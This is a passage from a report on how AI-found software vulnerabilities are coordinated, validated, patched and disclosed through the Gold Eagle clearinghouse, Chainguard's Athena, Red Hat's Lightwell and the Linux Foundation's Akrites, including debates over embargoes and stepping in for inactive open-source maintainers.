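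Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who had criticised Anthropic's dashboard, objects that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent", because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like and writing directly to maintainers. In her Luta Security post, she grants the smaller benefit that participants may spend less computing power on the same targets, and she told Cybersecurity Dive that the government could usefully stop its own agencies from scanning the same software twice.

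How much her objection matters depends on who takes part in Gold Eagle. Anthropic and OpenAI run very large searches, so an agreement between those two could spare maintainers many duplicate reports, even if thousands of independent researchers ignored it. The White House has not said whether either company coordinates its scanning through Gold Eagle, though SC Media reported in July that Anthropic was expected to take part. Some duplication may also be worthwhile, because a second model can find flaws that the first one missed.

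It is also unclear who will prevent conflicts between the clearinghouses. Moussouris counted three private efforts that started in the month before Gold Eagle's launch, which were Akrites from the Linux Foundation, Athena from the software security firm Chainguard, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. She argued that Gold Eagle partly overlaps with each of them, so adding it does not obviously reduce the confusion. Noah Ringler, who formerly led AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that he could not see why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could give the existing structures more resources. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, said there was "no need for the government to step in here" because the private sector was doing a great job.

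Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, was more welcoming than Stamos, even though his company runs a rival hub, Athena. He hopes the various hubs will work together and expects that for every flaw "there's going to be some flowchart about who you tell in what order", though nobody has published one yet.

### Validation and the shortage of analysts

Moussouris sees the most promise in checking findings. She says a clearinghouse that validates them, removes duplicates and routes the fixes would turn AI noise into something defenders can use, and "that is real value if it is executed well". Lorenc thinks the worry about false reports is "probably a bit outdated" because companies have become much better at using models like Mythos to separate real flaws from nonsense.

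Outside testers rejected few of the findings from Anthropic's programmes, which mostly supports Lorenc on whether a flaw is real. But they also found duplicates and often lowered the model's severity ratings, so maintainers still need someone to tell them whether a report is new and how serious the flaw is.

A flaw can also turn out to be more severe than it first appears. Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting associate director for vulnerability management, said in October that his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor denial-of-service flaw in a widely used product, the kind that only crashes or blocks a program, into one that let an attacker run code remotely. He added that he needs "to see proof" of a flaw's impact before he tells anyone to act on it, MeriTalk reports. Proving the impact of every reported flaw takes far more work than confirming that a program crashes.

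Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC "is not currently funded with enough analysts to handle a program of this size" and that, without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. CISA plans to manage the volume with automation. Gazlay said on 28 October that Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI front end to sort them and pick out the ones that need closer attention.

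Gazlay's phrase implies at least 200,000 cases, more than thirty times the roughly 6,400 findings that Anthropic's outside reviewers had checked by early November. Analysts could look closely at only a small part of the cases, so the front end would have to do nearly all the checking. The agencies have not published any test of how well it does this.

Many reports may never reach Gold Eagle. Lorenc expects finders to use it for flaws that need national coordination, not as "the first place you go when you find a vulnerability". Most people will still write to the vendor or maintainer first. That would reduce CERT/CC's workload, but Gold Eagle would also catch fewer duplicates, because it can merge only the reports it receives.

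Moussouris also complains more broadly that the government still lacks basic procedures for acting on reports. Her example is an incident at CISA. A researcher at the security firm GitGuardian found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository. Nine emails went unanswered, and the agency learned of the problem from a reporter in May. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) recounts how CISA later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". Because the researcher was reporting a mistake in CISA's own systems, the case is little evidence of how well CERT/CC's analysts coordinate flaws in other people's software. It does show that a correct report can get stuck when nobody has decided where it should go, and that decision matters more when many more reports are coming in.

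### Ranking: what BOD 26-04 can and cannot settle

CISA has published rules for ranking flaws, though it wrote them for federal agencies and not for Gold Eagle. In the same executive order, Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives that would speed up the defence of civilian government systems. On 10 June CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (BOD 26-04), which federal civilian agencies must follow. It replaced two earlier directives, one of which had set agencies deadlines for patching every flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. Agencies still have deadlines, but these now vary with the risk. Executive Gov lists the four criteria:

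1. whether the affected machine is publicly exposed;
2. whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws;
3. whether an attacker can fully automate the attack;
4. how much control the attacker would gain.

The deadline for the most critical flaws can be as short as three days, according to Mondaq, while agencies may defer action on low-risk ones. In some cases agencies must also check whether someone broke in before they installed the patch, since patching does not remove an intruder.

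The directive affects some private companies indirectly. It does not apply to federal contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with those that run systems for them (*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, 2026). FedRAMP, the government programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, is making its corresponding rules mandatory from 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). CISA encourages everyone else to adopt the approach.

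A hospital and a bank could both follow these criteria correctly and still patch flaws in different orders. For example, a second flaw might turn up in a program that technicians use to control computers remotely, when attackers have not yet used either flaw.

| | Hospital | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Image library | Inside a viewer on the internal network; a doctor has to open the file | Behind a public web page where customers upload photos of cheques; a server opens every file automatically |
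| Remote-control program | Open to the internet so that the scanner's manufacturer can service it | Runs only on a closed internal network |
| Patch first | Remote-control program | Image library |

The flaw's status in the catalogue of exploited flaws is the same for both, but their exposure differs, and the control an attacker would gain depends on what else the machine can reach. Even automation differs here, because the attack on the hospital has to wait for a doctor. Moussouris similarly concludes that two and possibly three of the directive's four criteria are subjective and specific to each organisation. She argues that a central clearinghouse cannot give a hospital, a bank and a federal agency one patch order and "always be right for all three".

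CISA's officials do not really dispute this. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", and Gazlay said in October that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored". Both leave each organisation to work out which vulnerabilities it can ignore. Gazlay urged federal agencies to keep full inventories of their equipment and to require vendors to provide a software bill of materials, which lists the components in each product. Without such a list, the hospital would have to guess whether its viewer contains the image library.

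A central ranking makes more sense for maintainers. Volunteers who maintain a piece of software may not know that a hospital depends on it, and if they receive ten reports in a week they have no good way to choose between them. The government may know which sectors foreign hackers and criminal gangs are targeting, and Cybersecurity Dive suggests that the clearinghouse could use that knowledge to tell developers which flaws to fix first. The agencies have not published how the models rank severity or which participants are in the pipeline, and Ollmann wants to see both before he decides whether Gold Eagle changes anything for defenders.

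Ranking also helps only people who have time to act on it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine in July that CISA's catalogue already held more than 1,600 flaws with mandatory deadlines, and that federal agencies were missing those deadlines. The new directive had loosened the deadlines for low-risk cases a month earlier, so his point may carry less weight now.

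### Getting patches to the people who need them

The experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive gave the most support to the clearinghouse's promised job of spreading the word about patches. Lorenc called it "a really important role for the government" to tell people about a vulnerability and then what to do about it. The clearinghouse could advise operators who cannot patch their specialised industrial machines on other ways to reduce the risk. It could also publicise fixes that users have written for old versions of open-source software that the project no longer supports.

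Small organisations might gain the most. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that sharing what AI has found could "level the playing field" for local governments and others without the staff to find flaws themselves. Trump's order also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. According to Mondaq, large organisations with good security teams are unlikely to notice much difference.

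Gold Eagle can tell the vendor of the hospital's viewer that the image flaw matters and how to fix it, but it cannot force the vendor to act. If a warning reached the hospital before the vendor's update, staff could disconnect the viewer or restrict which files it opens. An early warning would also give more people the details of an unfixed flaw, which is presumably why the administrators wanted a leak-proof system before they distributed anything.

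Krell's objection is harder to answer. He said coordination "does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources required to deploy fixes". Anthropic's figures support his point, since most of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects remain unpatched. Moussouris wants governments to fund open-source maintainers directly and to consider laws that would make commercial vendors liable for flaws in their software. Gold Eagle does neither, and the grants that Trump asked his budget office to look for were for detecting flaws. Officials on the press call did promise engineers to help with fixes, which would address Krell's point if there were enough of them. Officials have not said how many engineers there are or which projects the engineers have helped.

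### The dispute over Treasury's lead

Putting Treasury in charge makes some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and Treasury already works closely with them. At the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke mainly about protecting financial institutions. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) takes this as a sign that Gold Eagle will concentrate on the financial sector first.

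The experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive were nonetheless critical. Moussouris said that coordination "succeeds or fails on trust", and that researchers, maintainers and vendors have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and have working relationships with CISA. Treasury, she said, has neither the mission nor the relationships. Stamos argued that Congress had given the job to CISA, but that the Trump administration had hollowed out the agency, ended an important mechanism for working with industry and frozen many of its partnerships. He recommended restaffing CISA and rebuilding the relationships.

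Trust matters more for Gold Eagle than it would for a compulsory scheme, because a company with doubts can keep its findings to itself. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, cites a cybersecurity lawyer who warned that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Moussouris adds that one large store of unfixed flaws would be a "bug jackpot" for hackers.

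The practical arrangement has since moved some way towards what the critics wanted. CISA helps run Gold Eagle, and since September it has owned the platform it uses to coordinate disclosure. A researcher who reports a flaw to CISA does not have to deal with Treasury. Stamos's complaint about staffing still stands, because better software does not replace the people who used to maintain CISA's partnerships with industry.

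### Gold Eagle in December 2026

In July the White House said that Gold Eagle was already taking in and ranking flaws, but in late October Gazlay described the platform as still preparing for most of its cases. The number of cases he expects is large even compared with this year's record number of CVE entries, though many of them will presumably be duplicates or too minor to pursue.

The government has not published a list of participants. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) is one of the few public statements by a participant, and in it WaterISAC promises only to pass useful information on to its members. No public source shows whether Anthropic or OpenAI sends its findings to the clearinghouse. If neither does, Gold Eagle lacks two of the largest known sources of the reports it was created to sort.

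Treasury and CISA have not published Gold Eagle's budget or the number of analysts who work on it. They have not said who can read the unpublished flaws it holds or how they protect that information. They have also released no results, such as the number of reports received, duplicates merged or patches that reached users because of it.

Moussouris had asked for such figures. She advised the government to measure, before the programme got going, how many flaws organisations fix, how long each fix takes and how often the same bugs return, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". That starting point was about five months ago. VINCE-NT gives CISA's team better statistics on its cases, so the agency should be able to publish at least some of these numbers.

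## Athena and Lightwell: platforms run by companies

Two company platforms were already under way when Gold Eagle opened. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Lightwell in May 2026, and Chainguard, a US firm that sells hardened copies of open-source software, launched Athena on 15 June. Unlike Gold Eagle, both write fixes themselves and can deliver them to members or customers before the public learns of the flaw.

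Athena started with more than two dozen members (Chainguard, 2026). The founders include the banks BNY and JPMorganChase, the network companies Cisco and Cloudflare, and Corridor, the employer of Alex Stamos, who saw no need for a government clearinghouse. Many members use models they access through Glasswing or Daybreak to find software flaws, so Anthropic removed an obstacle to Athena in May when it let Glasswing partners share findings outside the programme.

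### One flaw on its way through Athena

Suppose the bank from the earlier comparison finds the image-library flaw while checking the web page where customers upload photos of cheques. It sends the finding to Athena through an encrypted portal. According to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*, the bank sets the embargo period and chooses whether to keep the finding private, share it with part of the coalition or open it to everyone.

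Chainguard then compares the finding with those from other members and merges duplicates. It traces when the faulty code entered the library and checks whether the newest version already contains a fix. The results go into a private feed in OSV, a standard format that lets software read which versions a flaw affects. Unlike Anthropic's public ledger, this process can catch duplicate reports of unpublished flaws, but only among the reports that members submit.

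Next, Chainguard writes a fix and builds a private version of the library. Members can install it through Chainguard Libraries, the company's commercial package service, for 30 days before disclosure, according to Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks*.

During the same period, network and security firms prepare what Chainguard calls non-patch mitigations, which are rules that block an attack without changing the vulnerable program. For example, a company that carries web traffic could reject any uploaded image with an impossible width. According to Chainguard's *Expanding Athena*, each firm describes the software it covers, the kinds of flaw it can block and how much notice it needs. Chainguard staff review the description, and a filter then sends the firm only the flaws that match. The firm accepts or declines each one, which helps Chainguard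 adjust the filter.

At the last stage, Chainguard hands the flaw and the fix to Akrites, the Linux Foundation's shared response team for open-source software, which takes them to the maintainers. If only old versions are vulnerable, Chainguard handles disclosure itself and publishes patch files that anyone can use.

Ordinary coordinated disclosure starts with the people who maintain the code, but Athena involves the two volunteers only at the end, when members can already install a fix. Chainguard says this is because many maintainers are unreachable, burned out or overwhelmed by bad reports. It estimates that even well-run disclosure might reach half of the projects at best, and says that only about 6% of one major programme's findings are fixed in the original projects. Chainguard does not name the programme, but Anthropic's dashboard showed the same share in May. The reasoning fits abandoned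 projects well, but it fits the two volunteers less well if they answer their mail, since they know the code and might spot a problem in Chainguard's fix before the bank installs it.

### Testing a fix that no maintainer has approved

Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard* describes how the company decides whether to trust an AI-generated patch. Any AI model can produce a plausible patch, but Chainguard has no maintainer's version to compare it with.

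Before anyone drafts a patch, Chainguard writes a test that exploits the flaw. For the image library, the test would be a picture with a false width that harms the unpatched version. The same picture must do no harm once the patch is in place. A test written after the patch might only confirm that the patch does what its author intended. Chainguard also runs the project's own tests before and after the change, and rejects the patch if anything new fails. AI reviewers try to find fault with each step, and the system asks a person when it cannot settle a question.

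The method is sound, but both checks have gaps. An exploit test proves only that one attack no longer works, and an attacker may find another way to exploit the same mistake. The second check is only as thorough as the project's tests, and a library run by two volunteers may have few.

Chainguard fixes several flaws in a library together, because one patch can undo another or expose a way around it. It then adapts the fixes to older versions and repeats all the checks on each. The private builds carry their own version label so scanners can tell them from the vulnerable original. When the maintainers release an official fix, Chainguard usually withdraws its own.

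### What Athena's figures count

| Date (2026) | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | Over 20,000 findings | Reports that Athena had processed |
| 15 June | Over 2,000 patches in 500 projects | Fixes that Chainguard had produced, whether or not the original projects had accepted them |
| 7 July | Over 40,000 findings | Reports that Athena had processed |
| 15 September | Still over 40,000 findings and over 2,000 patches | The same two totals |
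| Late November | 21,175 "validated zero days" | Flaws that Athena had confirmed |

Chainguard (2026) called the 40,000 "findings" in the headline of its July announcement and "vulnerabilities" in the text. Several findings can describe one vulnerability, and it is unclear from the announcement whether Chainguard counted before or after merging duplicates. Chainguard reported that 42% of the total were rated critical or high, but it has not explained who gave Athena's ratings. That matters because Anthropic's outside reviewers often lowered the ratings that its model had given.

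The November figure is about half of July's. Some of the other half were probably duplicates and others may still have been waiting for a check, so they were not necessarily false. "Zero days" is also a loose label here, because Chainguard acknowledges that a large share of the flaws it handles affect only old versions of libraries whose newest version is already safe.

The June and July totals had not changed by mid-September. Athena's intake had doubled in its first three weeks, so either members then sent far less or Chainguard stopped updating the number. The patch total had not changed since launch day, even though Chainguard described the system that writes patches in August.

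### The first disclosures came in September

At the launch in June, Chainguard promised the first disclosures for July. On 7 July it still expected to begin that month, but it did not. In a post on 15 September, its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said disclosures would begin on 28 September with a first batch of about 50 flaws. The Hacker News reprinted the post in November as *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Chainguard's website lists a post titled "Athena's disclosures begin", dated 28 September, and its Athena page confirms that disclosures have started but gives no total.

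Lorenc chose 50 low-risk flaws to find out what would break before thousands more followed. All of them were what he calls silent fixes. Suppose the two volunteers had rewritten their image-reading code three years ago and happened to remove the flaw. Nobody would have requested a CVE identifier, and the hospital's viewer might still contain the older code. A scanner that relies on the CVE catalogue would miss the flaw. The volunteers would have no reason to repair a version they had replaced, and would tell users to upgrade.

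For each silent fix, Chainguard planned to publish an OSV record of the affected versions, and a patch for the old versions in a public repository under the project's own licence. This is useful, and no CVE-based list provides it, but the hospital benefits only if its scanner reads the new records and the viewer's vendor applies the patch.

The first batch was therefore an easy test. The flaws were already gone from the current code, and nobody had to persuade a maintainer to accept anything. The 50 are about one in 800 of the findings Athena had processed. The dangerous findings, including those that let an attacker take over a machine without logging in, go through Akrites under embargo.

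Lorenc wrote that producing fixes had never been the bottleneck, and that disclosing them responsibly was. His post reports 2,000 patches for 40,000 findings, or one for every 20, which makes that claim doubtful. Duplicates, flaws that need no new patch, and patches that cover several findings would account for some of the gap.

### What Lightwell sells

Lightwell is for companies that cannot easily upgrade the software libraries they use. A bank's payment program may depend on a five-year-old version of a library, and moving to the newest version may mean changing the program and retesting all of it. Lightwell instead adapts the fix to the old version, which is called backporting, and the bank's developers download the repaired library from a Red Hat repository.

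Red Hat began selling two subscriptions in July. Lightwell Network gives customers a catalogue of repaired packages, with more than 6,500 at launch. Each package comes with a signature that proves its origin and a list of its components. Lightwell Clearinghouse adds the embargo service. Its customers can submit flaws and ask for a fix to the exact version they run. They are also told about flaws before they become public and learn when a fix will arrive, according to Rudra (2026) in *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act*.

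Red Hat at first sold the Clearinghouse only to financial firms. Poireault (2026) reported in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* that Red Hat opened the service to all customers on 6 October. Some customers may still be excluded, however, because Red Hat's *Lightwell* still describes the Clearinghouse as a selective offering for eligible organisations.

By the same date the two companies had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries. The 6,500 figure is much larger because it is a count of packages, and many of the fixes in them presumably deal with flaws that were already public. Staff test AI-written patches before customers receive them, according to ITPro's *IBM and Red Hat report hundreds of open source fixes*, and Red Hat sends its fixes to the original projects while keeping the embargo for Clearinghouse customers.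 ITPro does not report how many fixes maintainers accepted.

IBM and Red Hat back Lightwell with a $5 billion commitment to open-source security and, according to IBM's *Lightwell* (2026), more than 20,000 engineers. Much of that presumably supports a product the companies sell, so it differs from the grants that maintainers need.

Athena's private builds and Lightwell's packages are parts for organisations that build software, so they would not directly help the hospital, which bought a finished viewer. The hospital would be protected only if the vendor joined Athena or paid for Lightwell, and it might never learn whether the vendor had. Since August, Red Hat has offered Lightwell Network free to universities, non-governmental organisations and think tanks, but this does not help a commercial vendor.

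### The objection to early protection

Karan Saini of OpenUK, a British open-source industry body, says all these businesses pool findings privately, fix the flaws under embargo and give the fixed packages to paying subscribers or vetted members first. In *AI Openness*, Saini concludes that open-source security will increasingly depend on "commercial subscriptions and membership schemes". Access to the models that find the flaws is also restricted, so a small vendor may be unable to search its code with the strongest models and may get fixes later than the companies that can.

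Athena members can install the private build for 30 days before disclosure. Other customers of Chainguard Libraries get the repaired version on disclosure day. Everyone else has to either wait for the original project's release or build the library themselves from a patch file.

This arrangement gives Chainguard something to sell. In June it announced that organisations joining before the first disclosures would be "covered under embargo", so the risk of being left exposed is a reason to join. Its partners also benefit. Akamai's chief security officer, Boaz Gelbord, said that Athena lets Akamai protect its customers before attackers can exploit a flaw. Chainguard has since joined Project Glasswing and begun searching for flaws itself. In one six-hour run, Mythos helped it confirm more than a dozen flaws in a single project. Chainguard now finds flaws, stores other companies' findings, writes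 the fixes and sells the repaired software.

A long embargo makes early access more valuable, so Chainguard has a financial reason to disclose slowly. Its first disclosures came more than two months late, and if members could install the June patches immediately, some members were protected for 15 weeks before Athena disclosed anything. But nothing public suggests that Chainguard held back on purpose, and the first batch consisted of flaws that the projects had already fixed. Athena's process for setting embargoes is a better reason for concern, because the submitter chooses the timetable and is a member that can already install the fix.

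Companies justify the delay by saying that attackers can turn a published patch into an exploit within hours. The danger is real, and 30 days is not unusually long, since Anthropic will give maintainers the same time for severe flaws starting in January. Lorenc also argues that attacks now often begin before disclosure. The security firm Mandiant found in March that exploits appeared seven days before patches on average, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

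Those two arguments conflict. The embargo protects the hospital as well as the bank if no attacker knows about the image flaw, but if an attacker is already using it, the embargo keeps the hospital from learning about it and helps only the members. Chainguard watches each original project during the embargo for signs that someone else has found the flaw, but an attacker would have no reason to leave any there.

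A member could also defeat the embargo by comparing the private build with the public version to see what changed, as attackers do with ordinary patches. InfoQ's *Athena Coalition Brings Coordinated Defence to Open Source Security* lists embargo discipline among the likely problems if the coalition grows, along with trust and relations with maintainers. Katie Moussouris's warning about a "bug jackpot" was about the government's platform, but it applies to Athena too. Chainguard writes a working exploit for each flaw it tries to patch, so a thief would get the exploits as well as a list of flaws. The company runs each patching job in its own isolated virtual machine to limit the damage from a break-in.

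### How the companies answer it

Chainguard's main answer is that mitigations other than patches protect people who have never heard of Athena. A rural water plant or a hospital with one IT employee will not patch in time, so network and security companies block the attack for them. Chainguard considers 86% of the July findings reachable over a network, which suggests that blocking rules could help with many of them.

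How much these rules help depends on whose equipment sits between the attacker and the software. If the bank's upload page is behind a partner's network, the partner can block the bad image. The hospital's viewer opens files on an internal network, where only security software bought from a partner and running on the hospital's own machines could catch it. An attacker may also find a variant that the rule misses. Chainguard presents it as an advantage that most of the people it protects will never know there was a threat, but a hospital that does not know about the flaw has no reason to press its vendor for an update. The Athena page gives no figures for rules in use or attacks blocked.

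The patch files are a simpler benefit, since anyone running an old version, including the viewer's vendor, can use them without paying, and few maintainers would have written them. But attackers can read them the same day. The vendor starts testing that morning, while the bank may have finished testing weeks earlier.

Chainguard's best argument is that without a coalition, large banks and cloud companies with access to the strongest models would still find flaws in the libraries they use, but each would repair its own copy privately. Nobody would know what the others had fixed, the original projects might never hear about the flaws, and the hospital would be no safer. A coalition that merges the findings and promises to send fixes back is an improvement on that, even if its members benefit first.

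But this is an argument for pooling findings, which a neutral body could do without selling early access. Chainguard accepts part of that point, and gave the last stage to Akrites because a fix meant for everyone "can't sit inside any one vendor". A neutral body might find it harder to attract submissions, though, since early protection is one thing companies get in return for sharing.

Athena and Lightwell also create some of the duplication they are meant to prevent. Each builds its own repaired copies of open-source libraries, and each has its own embargo. Palo Alto Networks and JFrog work with both. Chainguard and Red Hat both take part in Akrites, so two reports of the same flaw could be matched there, but by then each company may already have written its own fix.

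## Akrites: a shared response team for open-source software

Akrites, which receives Athena's fixes from Chainguard, is a response team at the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the Linux kernel and many other open-source projects. The foundation launched it on 25 June 2026, and companies staff it jointly. The team takes in reports of flaws in widely used open-source software, prepares fixes and offers them to the code's maintainers. It does not sell repaired packages. The name comes from the akritai, who guarded the frontier of the Byzantine Empire, according to FOSS Force's *Akrites Puts Up a United Front Against AI-Wielding Black Hats* (2026).

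### Members, money and staff

The Linux Foundation (2026) named twenty founding members, counting GitHub separately from its owner, Microsoft. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon Web Services, the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, and the telecoms companies Ericsson and Vodafone. Chainguard and Red Hat also joined, although SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* notes that the announcement did not mention Athena.

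Each member must lend between one and ten engineers and pay a fee that depends on its membership tier, according to Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. That would make a team of 20 to 200 people, but the foundation has not published the actual number or how much of their time the engineers give. Seed funding comes from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund for the security of critical open-source projects, but the foundation did not give the amount.

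Christopher Robinson is chief technology officer of both Akrites and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the part of the Linux Foundation that develops security standards and tools. Francis Perron directs the response team.

### The image flaw in four stages

Suppose an AI company finds the flaw in the invented image library and sends it to Akrites. In the first stage, intake, every report starts at TLP:RED, the strictest level of a common labelling scheme for sensitive information, and only the team assigned to the case can open it, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*.

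At the second stage, the team uses language models to help check that the flaw is real and merge duplicates. Maintainers badly need this filtering. Linux creator Linus Torvalds said in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, also reports that security messages to the team behind the encryption library OpenSSL rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. By mid-August Akrites had received thousands of reports, and Robinson estimated that 30% were duplicates. Even 2,000 reports would leave about 1,400 after duplicates were removed, or between 7 and 70 for each engineer.

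Akrites is well placed to catch duplicate findings because Anthropic and OpenAI are both members, though the launch documents do not require either company to submit its findings. It also has competition, with Poireault counting five such coalitions announced within two months, including one for financial firms that another Linux Foundation group set up.

In the third stage, remediation, the team prepares a patch. In the fourth, synchronised disclosure, the fix and the public advisory come out together.

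The most detailed written timetable predates Akrites. It is in the *Security Policy* of OSS-SIRT, a response team that OpenSSF had set up earlier. Perron's title, "OSS SIRT Director", suggests that Akrites has absorbed that team. Under the policy, the team acknowledges a report within two business days, makes a first assessment within ten business days and normally aims to disclose within 90 days. If Akrites keeps these terms, they will fit badly with those of its member Anthropic, which will allow only 30 days for severe flaws from January. The first assessment alone could take nearly half of that time.

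### How Akrites differs from the distros list

Linux distributors such as Red Hat, which package thousands of open-source programs into an operating system, already get early notice of flaws through a private mailing list called the distros list. In August, Albert Veli (2026) worried on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, that Akrites would largely duplicate the distros list and split the community between parallel processes.

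Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle replied that the distros list comes in only at the fourth stage. In the invented case, the two volunteers would have to confirm and fix the image flaw themselves before writing to the list. The distributors would then build and test their packages in time for the release date. Akrites starts much earlier, when the flaw is still an unchecked report. Its scope is also wider, since much open-source software, including the copy inside the hospital's viewer, never passes through a Linux distribution.

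Coopersmith hoped that Akrites would use the distros list for its own fixes instead of creating another forum. Perron (2026) confirmed Coopersmith's account of the stages and wrote that Akrites wanted to use existing disclosure channels "without re-inventing anything". He was already looking into working with the distributors.

### "Maintainer of last resort"

A much angrier argument in the same thread began on 30 July, when Coopersmith passed on news from GNOME, a Linux desktop project. GNOME was cutting its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30, and its security team would stop forwarding reports to projects that ban AI-generated content. GNOME (2026) explained that reports made without AI had become unusual.

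The next day Eli Schwartz (2026), of the Linux distribution Gentoo, turned the discussion to Akrites. He had heard that it would declare itself the "maintainer of last resort" of any project that failed to fix its flaws "fast enough". He argued that the Linux Foundation would fork volunteers' projects (copy the code and develop it separately) and "fix it without you", instead of giving the volunteers the money they had lacked for 20 years.

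David Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, answered with the text of the announcement, which limits the role to critical packages with "no active maintainer". He was right on this point, since neither the announcement nor the founders' open letter, Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, allows the team to step in because a maintainer is slow. The letter sets a slightly stricter threshold than the announcement, with the role beginning when a package has "no one maintaining it".

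Sebastian Pipping (2026) noted that Wheeler's answer depends on what "active" means, and asked Akrites to state officially how many weeks without a fix, or without any activity, would make a maintainer inactive. Perron replied the next day but did not define the term.

Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior Linux kernel developer, suggested a method that Akrites might use, which comes from Andrew Nesbitt's *weekend at bernies* (2026). Nesbitt examined 5,874 code repositories behind heavily used packages and sorted them by whether anyone would answer a request:

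| Status | What happened in the past year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Regular changes by people, or a new release | 48.8% |
| Dormant | Little development, but someone with the power to change the code responded to something | 20.2% |
| Dead | The owner had archived the project, or people sent requests and nobody with that power acted | 12.1% |
| Unknown | No activity, and nobody sent a request | 18.9% |

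This method would protect most slow maintainers. If the two volunteers had closed a single bug report in the past year, their library would count as dormant at worst, even if they had ignored the image flaw for a month. The unknown cases, nearly a fifth of the total, are harder because a report from Akrites may be the first message anyone has sent in a year. The team would have to decide how long to wait for an answer while knowing about a flaw that others may also find, and a test based on a year's activity doesn't help with that decision.

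### Control of the code and control of the name

Maintainers keep their legal rights even if Akrites judges their project inactive. Emily Shepherd (2026) pointed out on the list that inactivity changes neither the copyright nor the licence. Open-source licences let anyone fork the code, but don't necessarily let the new team use the project's name.

The maintainers of pkgconf, a tool that helps programmers build software against the right libraries, have made this an explicit policy, which Schwartz quoted in full. They accept forks under a different name, but nobody else may call themselves the project's maintainer, "of last resort" or otherwise. Outsiders also may not describe pkgconf as abandoned or impose a deadline on it. If someone breaks these rules on behalf of a foundation's programme, the maintainers will ban the whole programme.

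Aaron Rainbolt (2026) thought the legal objection was a quibble. He gave the example of cJSON, a library that he said nobody was maintaining and in which AI tools had found many flaws. If Akrites had to rename the project to repair it, that would be "no big deal", since the Linux Foundation had already done the same with Valkey, its fork of the database Redis. Repairing the library under a new name is clearly better than leaving it vulnerable.

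A fix published under a new name is harder to deliver. Programmers usually install a library by name from a public registry, and the name belongs to whoever registered it. If that person has disappeared, Akrites can publish a repaired fork, but anyone who installs the library under its old name still gets the old code. Nesbitt found 1,414 dead or dormant packages with only one account that could publish a new version. According to the announcement, fixes will reach "everyone". That would require persuading either every user to switch or the registry to hand over the name.

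Some Akrites members could arrange for package names to be handed over, since GitHub owns npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and Sonatype maintains Maven Central, the main one for Java. This would protect far more people than a fork would, but it is also the step that maintainers like those of pkgconf would resent most. The launch documents do not cover it. They promise fixes only for a package's latest version, so companies stuck on an old one would still need a service like Lightwell.

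Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) considered it legitimate for an outside team to support neglected software, as Linux distributions already do, but found it hostile for Akrites to appoint itself to that role. He recalled the attack on xz-utils, a set of compression tools, in which someone using the name Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and planted a backdoor. The campaign included complaints that the project was not being maintained. A similar attacker could try to get Akrites to declare a project inactive, so Akrites staff would need to check who is making such complaints.

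### Who does the work, and who pays

Schwartz's other charge, that large companies send work to volunteers they have never funded, is overstated. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, managed by Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. But he is right that Akrites itself offers volunteers little money. Its members fund and staff the response team, and neither the announcement nor the letter contains a promise to pay maintainers. Only the head of the Rust Foundation, in a statement for the launch, spoke of financial support. Schwartz had also heard that members could pay their dues in AI computing credits, which does not match the terms Poireault reported.

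Paying maintainers might not be enough. Demi Marie Obenour (2026) argued that companies want a guarantee that someone will fix a flaw within a certain time, and that a lone maintainer, however well paid, cannot give one because one person needs time off. That is a good argument for a shared team. She also warned that a flood of fixes could overwhelm reviewers, even paid ones.

Russ Allbery (2026) pointed out that most small projects are hobbies. People maintain them largely because they enjoy it, and dealing with urgent security reports is among the least enjoyable parts. Many already have full-time jobs and no time for more paid work. Allbery read Akrites' position as a threat to take projects from volunteers who fall short and give them to paid staff. He conceded that this might be more reliable, but asked why the volunteers would then go on working. The published rules do not support his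 reading of the threat, but volunteers who expect a takeover may still give up before one happens.

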